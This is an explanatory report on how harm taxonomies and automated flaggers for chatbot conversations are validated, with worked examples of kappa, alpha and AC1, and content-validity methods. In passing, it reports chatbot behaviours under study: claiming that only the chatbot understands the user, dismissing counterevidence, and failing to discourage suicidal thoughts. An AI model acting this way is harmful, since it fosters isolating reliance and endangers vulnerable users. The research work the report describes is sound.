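# Validating taxonomies of conversational AI harms used by automated flaggers

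## Harm taxonomies, automated flaggers and what it means to validate them

A harm taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting harmful content or behaviour in conversations with chatbots. Chatbot companies use harm taxonomies to decide when to show a user a crisis helpline, to test new models and to estimate how common a problem is among their users. Academic researchers use them to study chat logs. A recent taxonomy, in *Safety Nudges* (2026), has fourteen categories under four headings: safety, welfare and privacy; reliability and scope; relational and social integrity; governance and misuse. *Safety Nudges* aims for a list short enough to check against a single transcript, not a complete list of harms.

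Two people can both accept "emotional reliance" as a harm and still disagree about whether it applies to a user who talks to a chatbot every night and has plenty of friends. A codebook should settle such cases by giving each category a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) wrote a codebook for the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They cut an initial 53 categories, which they call codes, to 28. Each code has a description and up to 12 positive and negative examples, with the reason each one fits or does not. A person who labels conversations with a codebook is a coder, though many papers say "annotator" or "rater". Usage of "taxonomy" varies too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*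 (2025) uses "taxonomies" for detailed guides that describe both the sensitive conversations and the replies the company wants from its model, which makes them partly codebooks.

The 19 logs held 391,562 messages and human coders are slow, so Moore and colleagues gave their codebook to a large language model, which labelled the messages. An automated classifier that labels messages in this way is called a flagger. Some flaggers run live. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small model over active conversations on its website and shows the user a banner with helplines when the model detects possible suicidal thoughts.

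### Content policy and psychological harm

Many categories in use come from content-policy taxonomies, which list content that a service does not allow. A table in OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, a safety document for that model, includes "harassment/threatening", "sexual/minors", "extremism" and "illicit/violent". A coder can decide whether a passage is a threat mostly from the passage itself.

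The same table also has rows for "emotional reliance" and "mental health", which are harder to judge from a transcript. OpenAI describes the concerning form of reliance as potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. But a coder sees only the transcript, and can't tell from it that a user has stopped calling their sister, for example, unless the user mentions it. Taxonomies of psychological and relational harm, which cover delusion, reliance, manipulation and the like, all have this difficulty to some degree.

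*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for three ways a chatbot might disempower someone: distorting the user's picture of reality, taking over the user's value judgments, and taking over decisions or actions that ought to express the user's values. The researchers claimed to measure only the "potential" for each, because they mostly couldn't see users' values or later actions. They found severe potential for reality distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This is the rate of risky conversations, and the rate at which people came away with false beliefs could be lower or higher. The researchers did find some users, though, who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and then regretted it.

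OpenAI's table has a row for "self-harm/instructions", which is a kind of text, and another for "self-harm/intent", which is a state of mind.

### From one conversation to a published count

The following invented conversation is hard to label. A user says they are writing a novel and asks how a character would overdose. Many messages later, the user says that the character is partly themselves. The chatbot replies that it alone understands them.

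Suppose this conversation went through Moore and colleagues' procedure. For each code, the language model received one target message and the three messages before it, and returned a score from 0 (no match) to 10 (a perfect match). A message got a label if its score reached a cut-off, which was seven for most codes and nine for those concerning harm to self or others. The chatbot's last reply would probably get a label, since one of the codes covers claims that the chatbot uniquely understands or supports the user. A label for the user's remark is less certain. The code for suicidal thoughts requires the user to explicitly express suicidal ideation, a desire for self-harm or an intent to die, and "the character is partly me" is not explicit. A score of seven or eight would be below the cut-off of nine. The model's input would also leave out the overdose question, which gives the remark its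 meaning, because it lies more than three messages back.

A label can apply to a message, an exchange, a whole conversation or a user, and much depends on this choice of unit of analysis. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but read differently after earlier signs of distress. Those signs may even appear in a separate conversation.

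In the study by Moore and colleagues, the model flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts. Two of the researchers read all 81 and kept 69 in the count. Their review removed false flags but could not recover messages the model had missed, which the researchers point out might include users writing about suicide in euphemisms.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. A conversation with only implicit indicators could add to the second figure but not the first. OpenAI warned that such estimates might change materially as it refined its taxonomies.

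Caveats like these tend to get lost when a figure is repeated. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) quoted OpenAI's wording, multiplied 0.15% by 900 million users, and reported "over 1.35 million people expressing suicidal plans or intent" every week. The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't justify describing users with indicators of potential intent as people expressing intent.

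A well-specified count needs a more detailed definition. On self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) asks in how many conversations per calendar year a US user seeks support from a conversational AI system over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This counts conversations based on what the chatbot did, whereas OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users based on what they wrote. The hard conversation might not be counted, because its user asked for help with a novel.

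California law will require companies to report counts of this sort. The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required the number of times an operator had "detected exhibitions of suicidal ideation". The enacted wording is easier to satisfy honestly, because an operator can count the notices it sent without knowing the state of mind of the people who saw them.

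### Four levels of measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have worked on for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a four-level scheme from a 2001 article by Robert Adcock and David Collier in the *American Political Science Review*. The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. The instrument is whatever produces the labels, such as a classifier, or coders with guidelines and a rule for combining their answers. The measurements are the results. Their running example is text that demeans social groups, but the scheme also fits the work of Moore and colleagues.

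| Level | Demeaning text (Wallach and colleagues) | Suicidal thoughts (Moore and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Every meaning of "text that demeans social groups" | Everything people mean by "suicidal" |
| Systematized concept | Chosen groups and listed patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease | A user message that explicitly expresses suicidal ideation, desire for self-harm or intent to die |
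| Instrument | Coders with guidelines, who count each pattern; a rule that sums the counts | A language model with the codebook, a cut-off of nine, human review of every flag |
| Measurement | A number for each output of the system | 69 messages |

The scheme is useful because it separates conceptual disputes, about whether the systematized concept is the right one, from operational disputes, about whether the instrument captures it. Moore and colleagues use the term "AI delusions" where newspapers use "AI psychosis", because a delusion is a symptom and psychosis is a diagnosis. That choice is conceptual, and no amount of labelled data could settle it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, compares two definitions of hate speech, one as speech that promotes violence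 and the other as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A flagger that perfectly detects speech meeting the first definition will still miss much of the speech that meets the second.

Fiction produces both sorts of dispute, which is one reason the hard conversation includes a novelist. Moore and colleagues had an operational problem. They had decided that role-play should not count as a user's true statement, but they needed many rounds of revision before their model would separate the two. Anthropic made a different decision. According to its published protocol, its detection systems should also respond to fictional content with significant themes of suicide or self-harm, and to users who want to help somebody else. A flag on a novelist with no suicidal thoughts is therefore an error in Moore and colleagues' system but correct in Anthropic's.

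Wallach and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotyping in language models, whose makers gave crowdworkers only a broad definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. When workers given such a definition disagree, nobody can tell whether they were careless or had different concepts in mind.

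In practice the levels affect one another. Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility will lead researchers to revise their definitions. Moore and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own during development and changed the codebook where the two disagreed. This is sensible, but if researchers keep adjusting a definition until the model can follow it, the definition may drift towards whatever the model can easily detect.

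### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or repeated runs of the same flagger, give the same labels. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using those labels, for a stated purpose, as measurements of the harm they name.

An invented example shows the difference between them. Suppose the rule in a codebook is to label a conversation "suicide risk" whenever the user names a method of suicide. Two coders apply it to the same 20 conversations and agree on all 20, labelling the ten that name a method. Someone then interviews the 20 users and learns that five had been thinking about suicide. Only two of the five had their conversations labelled. The other three never named a method; they wrote about being tired, or about not being around next year. The other eight labelled conversations were written by novelists, nurses and worried friends.

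The coders agree on 100% of the labels, but only two of the ten labels are correct (20% precision), and they identify only two of the five people at risk (40% recall). The labels therefore put the number of people at risk at twice the true figure. A third coder or a good flagger would reproduce this count exactly.

Low reliability limits validity. If two coders give one conversation opposite labels, one of them is wrong. Validation therefore usually starts by measuring agreement between coders, using statistics such as kappa that account for agreement by chance. A measure of agreement applies only to the judgment the coders made. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. That figure doesn't show whether clinicians would agree about which users showed suicidal intent, the judgment behind the 0.15%.

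Validity also depends on the stated use. Anthropic's banner is only a brief distraction to a novelist flagged by mistake, and it might reach someone in danger, so a flagger that errs toward flagging suits that purpose. But the same flags would give a poor estimate of how many users are suicidal. Wallach and colleagues hold that evidence of validity in one context does not carry over to another, and that researchers must re-examine an instrument for each new use.

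They list seven kinds of evidence, which they call lenses. For a flagger of emotional reliance, face validity requires only that the definition and labels look reasonable. Content validity requires that they cover the important parts of reliance and nothing else. The flagger has convergent validity if its flags agree with an established measure of reliance, and discriminant validity if they differ from a measure of something else, such as frequency of use. It has hypothesis validity if the flags fit what people already know about reliance, and predictive validity if they predict something related to reliance but outside the concept. Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring at all, such as the effect on lonely users when their chatbot suddenly becomes cooler towards them.

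Wallach and colleagues argue that testing a flagger against a labelled dataset covers only one narrow sense of validity. The 20 conversations support this, since a flagger that copied those two coders would score 100% on their labels whether or not the labels were valid.

### The argument from flags to harm

Anyone who reads a count of flagged conversations as a count of harm relies on six premises, usually without stating them.

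1. Coders apply the categories consistently. If they do not, the hard conversation counts or fails to count depending on who happened to read it.
2. The categories represent the harm they name. "Names a method of suicide" did not represent suicide risk.
3. No harm in scope is missing from the taxonomy. A content-policy taxonomy has a place for the overdose question and may have none for a chatbot's claim that it alone understands the user.
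4. The boundaries between categories are settled. The hard conversation could be self-harm, emotional reliance or both. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one risk, so its weekly figures of 0.07% for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for suicidal planning and 0.15% for emotional attachment do not add up to 0.37% of users.
5. The flagger labels as coders do. When Moore and colleagues checked their model's flags by hand, they upheld 85% of those for suicidal thoughts but only 62% of those for violent thoughts, 82 out of 133.
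6. Flags correspond to real harm outside the conversation. The user in the hard conversation may be in danger, or may be a novelist drawing on a bad year long past. Transcripts can certainly hold what nobody else knows: NPR's report is about Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts that her therapist had no idea of, and who died by suicide in February 2025.

The conclusion needs all of the premises, because each can fail while the others hold. In the example of the 20 conversations, the coders were consistent and the flagger was faithful, but the count was still double the true number. Failures can also offset each other. If a missing category lowers the count and wrongly flagged conversations with crime writers raise it, the total could be close to the true number by luck, and nobody could tell.

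Weaker claims require less validation. A company that wants to know whether a new model has reduced a problem can use a flagger that overcounts, provided it overcounts by the same factor before and after. OpenAI's estimate that its October 2025 update cut undesired responses by 65% to 80% is such a claim, and it depends on the taxonomy and the flagger staying the same between the two measurements. OpenAI cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools evolve.

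## How agreement between coders is measured

To test whether coders apply a category consistently, researchers have several coders label the same messages independently, then compare the labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of messages to which two coders gave the same label. With three or more coders, researchers can calculate the share of coder pairs that agree on each message, then average those shares across all messages.

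Percent agreement is easy to misread because coders can often agree by chance. In an example from Krippendorff's *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), two coders, Meg and Owen, answer yes or no for ten items. Meg says yes to two items and Owen to four, but only one item gets a yes from both. They agree on six of the ten items, or 60%. If they had answered at random, with Meg saying yes 20% of the time and Owen 40%, they would be expected to both say yes to 8% of the items (0.2 × 0.4) and both say no to 48% (0.8 × 0.6), and so to agree on 56%. *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, calls raw agreement the most primitive approach, and clearly inadequate, because it makes no allowance for chance agreement.

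### Correcting for chance

The usual corrections all have the same form. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

agreement beyond chance = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The result is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often. The measures differ in how they estimate C.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders who both label every item. Chance agreement, C, is based on how often each coder uses each label, as above, so Meg and Owen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09.

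Fleiss' kappa pools the labels before calculating C. Meg and Owen gave 6 yeses in 20 labels, a rate of 30%, so C is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 and kappa is 0.05. This is lower than Cohen's kappa, which uses each coder's own rate, because pooling lowers kappa when the rates differ, and Owen says yes twice as often as Meg. Pooling seems better for testing a codebook, since two coders with such different rates are hardly applying it in the same way. Fleiss' kappa also works for more than two coders, and different people can label different items, provided every item has the same number of labels. That suited Moore and colleagues, who had seven coders but only three for each message.

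Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone drew pairs of labels at random from the whole pool. The draws are without replacement, which makes alpha slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa in small samples. For yes-or-no labels from two coders, with n labels in total, alpha is

1 − (n − 1) × (number of split items) / (number of yeses × number of noes)

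For Meg and Owen, this is 1 − (19 × 4) / (6 × 14) = 0.095. Alpha's main advantage is that it can be calculated when some labels are missing. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four coders label 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One item has only one label, which is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with. Alpha for the remaining 40 labels is 0.74.

Gwet's AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that coders know the answer for most items and guess only on the hard ones, choosing evenly among the categories. With two categories, Gwet estimates the share of guesses from how mixed the labels are, using 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of yeses. This is 1 when yeses and noes are equally common and 0 when every label is the same. Guesses match half the time, so C = 2p(1 − p). For Meg and Owen, C is 0.42 and AC1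 is 0.31, more than three times their kappa. With q categories, C is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by q − 1.

| Measure | What coders do by chance | Number of coders | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No allowance for chance | Any | Yes, using the pairs that exist | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Label at random, each at their own rates | Two | No | Yes, with weights |
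| Fleiss' kappa | Label at random, all at the pooled rates | Any, if equal for every item | No | Not in its usual form |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Draw from the pool of actual labels | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guess evenly, but only on hard items | Any | Yes, in its general form | In a variant, AC2 |

### Severity scales and multiple labels

Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, so two coders who rate a conversation "severe" and "harmless" disagree more than two who rate it "severe" and "moderate". It compares the total weighted disagreement with the total expected by chance. The most common weights are the square of the distance between the ratings, so on a four-point scale a difference of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9.

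Data in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977) show how much the choice of weights affects weighted kappa. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and classed multiple sclerosis as certain, probable, possible or doubtful. They chose the same class for only 64 patients (43%), and Cohen's kappa is 0.21. Of their 85 disagreements, 64 were by one step, 17 by two and four by three. If each disagreement is weighted by the square of its distance in steps, the observed disagreement is 64 + (17 × 4) + (4 × 9) = 168. About 353 would be expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 168/353 = 0.52. Weighting by the distance itself gives 0.38. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the researchers say which weights they used.

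Weighting can also hide the disagreement that matters most for a count. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of these patients, nearly twice as many as the New Orleans neurologist, who diagnosed it in 44. For 33 patients, the Winnipeg neurologist said "certain" and the New Orleans neurologist said "probable", which squared weights treat as a minor difference. Anyone who plans to publish a count of severe conversations should measure agreement on whether each conversation is severe or not. For "certain" against everything else, the neurologists' kappa is 0.34.

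Alpha handles ordered scales by changing the measure of distance. The ordinal form bases the distance between two ranks on how many labels fall between them, so a step across a heavily used part of the scale counts for more. In Krippendorff's example with the missing labels, alpha rises from 0.74 to 0.82 when the categories are treated as ranks.

When a message can have several labels at once, the simplest approach is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the ways chatbots refuse requests, where one refusal might contain both an apology and a moral judgment. Another approach is to calculate alpha using a distance between sets of labels that gives partial credit for overlap. This produces one figure for the whole taxonomy but doesn't show which categories coders disagreed on.

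### Twenty messages about counterevidence

One of Moore and colleagues' codes applies to chatbot messages that explicitly minimise, rationalise or dismiss credible evidence, such as evidence against a user's theory. Three coders labelled the same 20 messages for this code. All three said no to 16 messages, and each of the other four got one yes and two noes.

The three coders make three pairs. On the 16 unanimous messages all three pairs agree, and on the four split messages only one pair does. Average pairwise agreement is therefore (16 + 4 × ⅓) / 20 = 0.867. (The paper lists "agreement" of 0.800, which is the share of messages on which all three coders agreed.)

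There are 60 labels, 4 of them yes, so the pooled rate of yeses is 0.067.

- **Fleiss' kappa.** C = 0.067² + 0.933² = 0.876, and kappa = (0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = −0.07.
- **Krippendorff's alpha.** Dₒ = 1 − 0.867 = 0.133. Dₑ = (2 × 4 × 56) / (60 × 59) = 0.127. Alpha = 1 − 0.133/0.127 = −0.05.
- **Gwet's AC1.** C = 2 × 0.067 × 0.933 = 0.124, and AC1 = (0.867 − 0.124) / (1 − 0.124) = 0.85.

So the same 60 labels show either no agreement beyond chance or excellent agreement, depending on the measure. The results differ because yes labels are rare. When 93% of labels are no, two labels picked at random match 88% of the time, which leaves coders little room to do better than chance. Gwet instead assumes that lopsided labels indicate coders seldom had to guess, so C is small. With two categories, the C in AC1 is exactly 1 minus the C in Fleiss' kappa. The two measures are closest when yes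 and no are equally common and differ more as either becomes rare.

Rarity alone doesn't produce a kappa near zero, though. For the code covering chatbot messages that facilitate violence, the coders also unanimously answered no on 16 of the 20 messages, but they mostly agreed about the other four.

| | Dismisses counterevidence | Facilitates violence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with no yeses | 16 | 16 |
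| Messages with one yes | 4 | 1 |
| Messages with three yeses | 0 | 3 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.07 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Kappa and alpha differ greatly between the two codes, while percent agreement and AC1 differ by only 0.10. For counting harms, the difference between the codes is surely large. If one coder says that a message facilitates violence, there is a 90% chance that another coder who read it says so too, but the chance is zero if the first coder says that a message dismisses counterevidence.

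### Is low kappa a paradox?

Many statisticians call it a paradox that coders can agree on nearly everything and still have a kappa near zero. Their best argument is that kappa depends on how common true cases are in the sample, even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. For example, two coders might each catch 90% of true cases and wrongly label 5% of other messages, independently of each other. If half of the messages are true cases, the coders agree on 86% of them and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are true cases, they agree on 90%, but kappa falls to 0.23. It seems unfair to call the same coders unreliable just because true cases are rarer.

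The same effect appears in real data. Li and colleagues compared a language model's labels with agreed human labels on 77 refusals. For each of two features, the model made three errors and matched the human label 96.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.92 for the more common feature and 0.55 for the rarer one. For a third feature, hedging, the model and the humans labelled every refusal "no". Agreement was perfect, but kappa was undefined because A and C were both 1, so the formula gave zero divided by zero.

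Defenders of kappa reply that it correctly shows when coders have distinguished nothing. Krippendorff holds that reliability is absent when coders can't tell the items apart, or when their labels might as well be random draws from the overall pool of labels. The labels for the 20 messages about counterevidence fit that description. If the three coders had never read the messages and had each said yes at random 6.7% of the time, their expected pairwise agreement would have been 0.876, for an AC1 of 0.86, slightly better than the real coders managed. If they had said no to every message, their AC1 would have been 1.

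The example of imaginary coders with a constant error rate also supports using kappa. When 2% of messages are true cases, each coder correctly labels 1.8% of all messages "yes" and wrongly labels another 4.9% "yes", so almost three in four of their yes labels are wrong. The coders are as skilled as before, but their labels are much worse, and counting the yes labels would give more than three times the true number of cases. Critics are right that kappa is a poor measure of the coders' skill, but the argument from flags to harm depends on the quality of labels from ordinary traffic, where most harms are rare. For that purpose, a low kappa is a warning, and AC1 on its own could be badly misleading.

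A code with a kappa of −0.07 may still be usable. The 20 messages may have included no clear case of it. Moore and colleagues looked at the disagreements and noted that some messages marked yes lacked the explicit comparison with other evidence that the codebook requires. This suggests that one coder was reading the definition loosely, which more training might fix. The sensible next step is to find more messages that might fit the code and test agreement again.

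### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often judge a kappa by a table of adjectives from Landis and Koch. A negative value is "poor", up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent names for discussing the multiple sclerosis data. They gave no argument for the cut-offs and called them "clearly arbitrary". On their scale, agreement on the counterevidence labels is "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

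The other common rule accepts data at 0.80 or above and allows tentative conclusions from about 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the figure of 0.80 to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff, who had observed that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be statistically insignificant when the data's reliability is below 0.8. This justifies the threshold only for studies of correlations that measure reliability with alpha and whose coders disagree at random. Computational linguists later adopted the rule for kappa and for data used to train classifiers. Reidsma and Carletta give no separate rationale for the lower figure.

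Reidsma and Carletta tested the use of a fixed kappa threshold by simulating coders whose mistakes they could control. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to produce different values of kappa, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. Random mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas. Its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because some of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score was inflated because the test labels had the same fault. The kappa below which this happened depended on how strongly the features predicted the true label. It was about 0.55 for very strong relationships, but for weak ones the score could be inflated even at kappas above 0.8. Reidsma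 and Carletta concluded that no single threshold can work, and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreement.

Neither argument is about counting how often a harm occurs. Even random mistakes can badly distort a count if the harm is rare, because there are so many harmless messages to mislabel. The imaginary coders would report 47.5% where the truth is 50%, which is good enough for most purposes, but 6.7% where the truth is 2%. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of notes from the University of York, points out that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. Calculating the count separately from each coder's labels is a more direct check than any threshold. The neurologists labelled 84 and 44 cases as certain, so a count of certain cases from either of them would be untrustworthy.

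### Small samples and pooled figures

Twenty messages per category is a small sample for estimating kappa. One of Moore and colleagues' codes marks a chatbot's claim to a unique connection with the user. All three coders said yes to four messages and no to ten, and they split on the other six, which gives a kappa of 0.56. If the 20 messages are treated as a random sample, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.85, or from "fair" to "almost perfect" agreement. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.10 would take about 165 messages.

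The approximation fails for the counterevidence code because no message in the sample received more than one yes. With no unanimous yes in 20 messages, the true share of unanimous yeses could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% level. If it were 14%, and the remaining messages divided as they did in the sample, kappa would be roughly 0.64. Agreement on this code could therefore be anywhere from very poor to fairly good.

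Positive cases are scarce. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05% for messages with signs of suicidal ideation or intent, a random sample would need about 40,000 messages to include 20 of them. Researchers therefore use samples enriched with likely positives. Moore and colleagues, for example, drew half of their test messages from those their model had marked as matches. This makes the test practical, but kappa could be much lower in ordinary traffic than in the enriched sample, as it was for the imaginary coders.

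Pooling the categories gives a larger sample, but it can hide weak agreement on individual codes. Moore and colleagues' main figure for agreement between coders, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.613, covers all 560 labelled messages across 28 codes. The kappas for single codes range from −0.11 to 0.93, with an average of 0.53. Eight are below 0.40 and only five are above 0.80. One of the weakest, at 0.17, is for messages that ascribe grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. All three coders did not agree that the code applied to any of the 20 messages they labelled for it. Yet the study's model applied it to 37.5% of all chatbot messages, one of the paper's more striking results. A reader who saw only the pooled kappa would have no reason to doubt that percentage. Moore and colleagues do publish the figures for every code and warn that agreement varies considerably.

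Pooling averages good codes with bad ones, and it can also raise kappa when coders agree only by chance. Suppose two coders ignore the messages and say yes at random, 90% of the time for one code and 10% of the time for another. Kappa is zero for each code. If the two codes are pooled, half of all labels are yes, so chance agreement (C) is 0.50. The coders still agree 82% of the time, so kappa is 0.64, only because both say yes more often to the same code. In Moore and colleagues' sample, the share of yeses varied from 7% for dismissing counterevidence to 68% for positive affirmation, so some of the pooled kappa of 0.613 probably comes from this effect.

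Mixing two kinds of sample has a similar effect. Kappa was 0.56 among the randomly chosen messages and 0.44 among those the model selected, but it was higher than either when the two samples were pooled.

### What raises agreement, and what lowers it

According to Krippendorff, a reliability test should reproduce the process that generates the real data. If strangers working from a codebook will produce the real labels, similar strangers should take the test. Often a paper's authors take it instead. All seven of Moore and colleagues' coders were co-authors who knew the codebook well. People who have argued for months about what "grand significance" means share an understanding that the codebook may not contain, so they are likely to agree more than newcomers would. Their kappas were low even with this advantage, which makes the low values more worrying.

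Discussion before labelling has a similar effect. Li and colleagues refined their taxonomy of refusals in three rounds of pilot coding, each with 20 to 25 responses. After each round, the coders discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Two authors then independently labelled 100 new responses. Kappa was 1.0 for both whether the chatbot had complied and the reason it gave, and averaged 0.953 for the features of its wording. Training coders this way is good practice, and using new responses made this a fair test of those two people. But the test doesn't show how much of their agreement came from the written definitions and how much from the discussions, which a third coder with only the codebook could have settled.

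Li and colleagues avoided the worse mistake of calculating agreement after adjudication, in which coders discuss each disputed item until they settle on a label. Adjudication often improves the labels, but any agreement measured afterwards is perfect because the coders have already resolved their disputes. Two researchers produced Moore and colleagues' count of 69 suicidal messages, resolving every disagreement by discussion. The final count may well be more accurate than either researcher's own, but readers can't tell from it how much the two initially disagreed.

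Agreement can be very low when raters have no shared codebook, even if they are experts. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that helps people foresee harms from the AI applications they are building. The 42 participants produced 895 distinct harms. Three raters, from a group of seven with experience in responsible AI, then assessed each harm. They used a four-point scale to say how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would severely affect the person concerned. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. (A caption in the same paper gives 0.11 and 0.10.) These figures use squared weights, which penalize small disagreements only lightly. For severity, kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.31, so some pairs agreed less than would be expected by chance.

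One of the harms was possible damage to a journalist's reputation from a faulty article summary. Its three raters gave it a 1, a 3 and a 4 for likelihood, and their severity scores were just as far apart. Raters had to decide for themselves what "severely" meant, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' backgrounds and experiences led them to different answers. Better definitions might not remove this kind of disagreement. A lack of variation in the scores probably also lowered measured agreement, since most likelihood scores in the sample that the paper prints are 3.

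After using the tool, people could list more harms on their own, but Wang and colleagues found no significant change in how likely or severe those harms were. Because agreement on the ratings was low, a real change could easily have gone undetected. Krippendorff had this danger in mind when he proposed a threshold of 0.80.

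## Whether the categories represent the harm: content validity

Two coders can agree on every label and still count the wrong thing, as they did when their codebook told them to label any conversation that named a method of suicide. The second premise in the argument from flags to harm is that the categories represent the harm they name, which is called content validity. To test it, researchers examine the categories and their definitions, usually with help from people who know the harm well.

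COSMIN, an initiative that sets standards for health questionnaires, defines content validity as the degree to which an instrument's content adequately reflects what it should measure, and face validity as the degree to which it appears to. (The systematic review *Child-Report Measures of Occupational Performance* gives both definitions.) Content validity is harder to establish than face validity because someone qualified has to compare each category with a written account of the harm.

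The US Food and Drug Administration recommends establishing a patient questionnaire's content validity before any other property, according to *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018). That order would also suit harm taxonomies, so that researchers don't train coders on a category that turns out to be irrelevant.

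### Three questions from health research

Terwee and colleagues developed the COSMIN standards for content validity through a Delphi study, in which panelists rate proposals, read each other's arguments and rate again. The study involved 159 experts from 21 countries over four rounds and produced ten criteria: five for relevance, one for comprehensiveness and four for comprehensibility.

An item is relevant if it belongs to the concept, for the people and purpose in question. Relevance can be hard to judge even when the concept is familiar. Terwee and colleagues ask whether "I have energy" belongs in a questionnaire about fatigue or measures something slightly different, such as vitality. Similarly, in a taxonomy of chatbot harms, talking to a chatbot every night might be part of emotional reliance or just heavy use.

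A measure is comprehensive if it leaves out no important part of the concept. Patients typically suggest items when researchers ask what a questionnaire is missing, but it is often unclear whether these items are new aspects of the concept or variations on what the questionnaire already covers. Estimating how much a taxonomy leaves out requires methods other than asking people what is missing.

An instrument is comprehensible if the people who use it understand it as its makers intended. For a questionnaire, those people are patients, and the COSMIN steering committee decided that patients, not professionals, should judge whether it is comprehensible. By the same reasoning, coders should judge whether a codebook is.

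Coders use a codebook to label other people's conversations, so it is closer to a scale that a clinician fills in after seeing a patient than to a questionnaire that patients answer about themselves. COSMIN's methods can also be applied to such scales, according to *COSMIN systematic review and meta-analysis of the measurement properties*, which reviews one for psychotic symptoms, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale. Moore and colleagues consulted that scale when they wrote their codes for delusional conversations.

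### From a definition to a second round of ratings

Most content validity studies follow similar steps. *Do Loss Aversion and the Ownership Effect Bias Content Validation Procedures?* (Svihla and Gallup, 2021) describes these steps for survey questions, and they also work for harm categories.

Researchers begin by defining the domain. A panel of experts can't judge whether nightly use is relevant to emotional reliance until the researchers have decided whether reliance means exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, as in OpenAI's description, or any use of a chatbot for comfort. The experts can review this definition before they see any categories.

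The researchers then choose a panel of experts. Several guides recommend at least three, while the COSMIN standards require at least seven for a rating of "very good". Each expert rates every category independently. Svihla and Gallup gave their experts a one-page definition of the concept, the full wording of each question, a four-point relevance scale and a space for comments. For a taxonomy, the experts should see the whole codebook entry, including exclusions and examples, because a category's name can be relevant when its definition is not.

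After experts rate the categories, the researchers drop or rewrite the weak ones and ask for new ratings. Experts' comments are particularly useful here, because researchers can't tell from a low score whether an expert objects to the category or to its wording. A new panel gives better evidence in the second round, just as newcomers test a codebook better than the people who wrote it do.

### Eight experts out of ten

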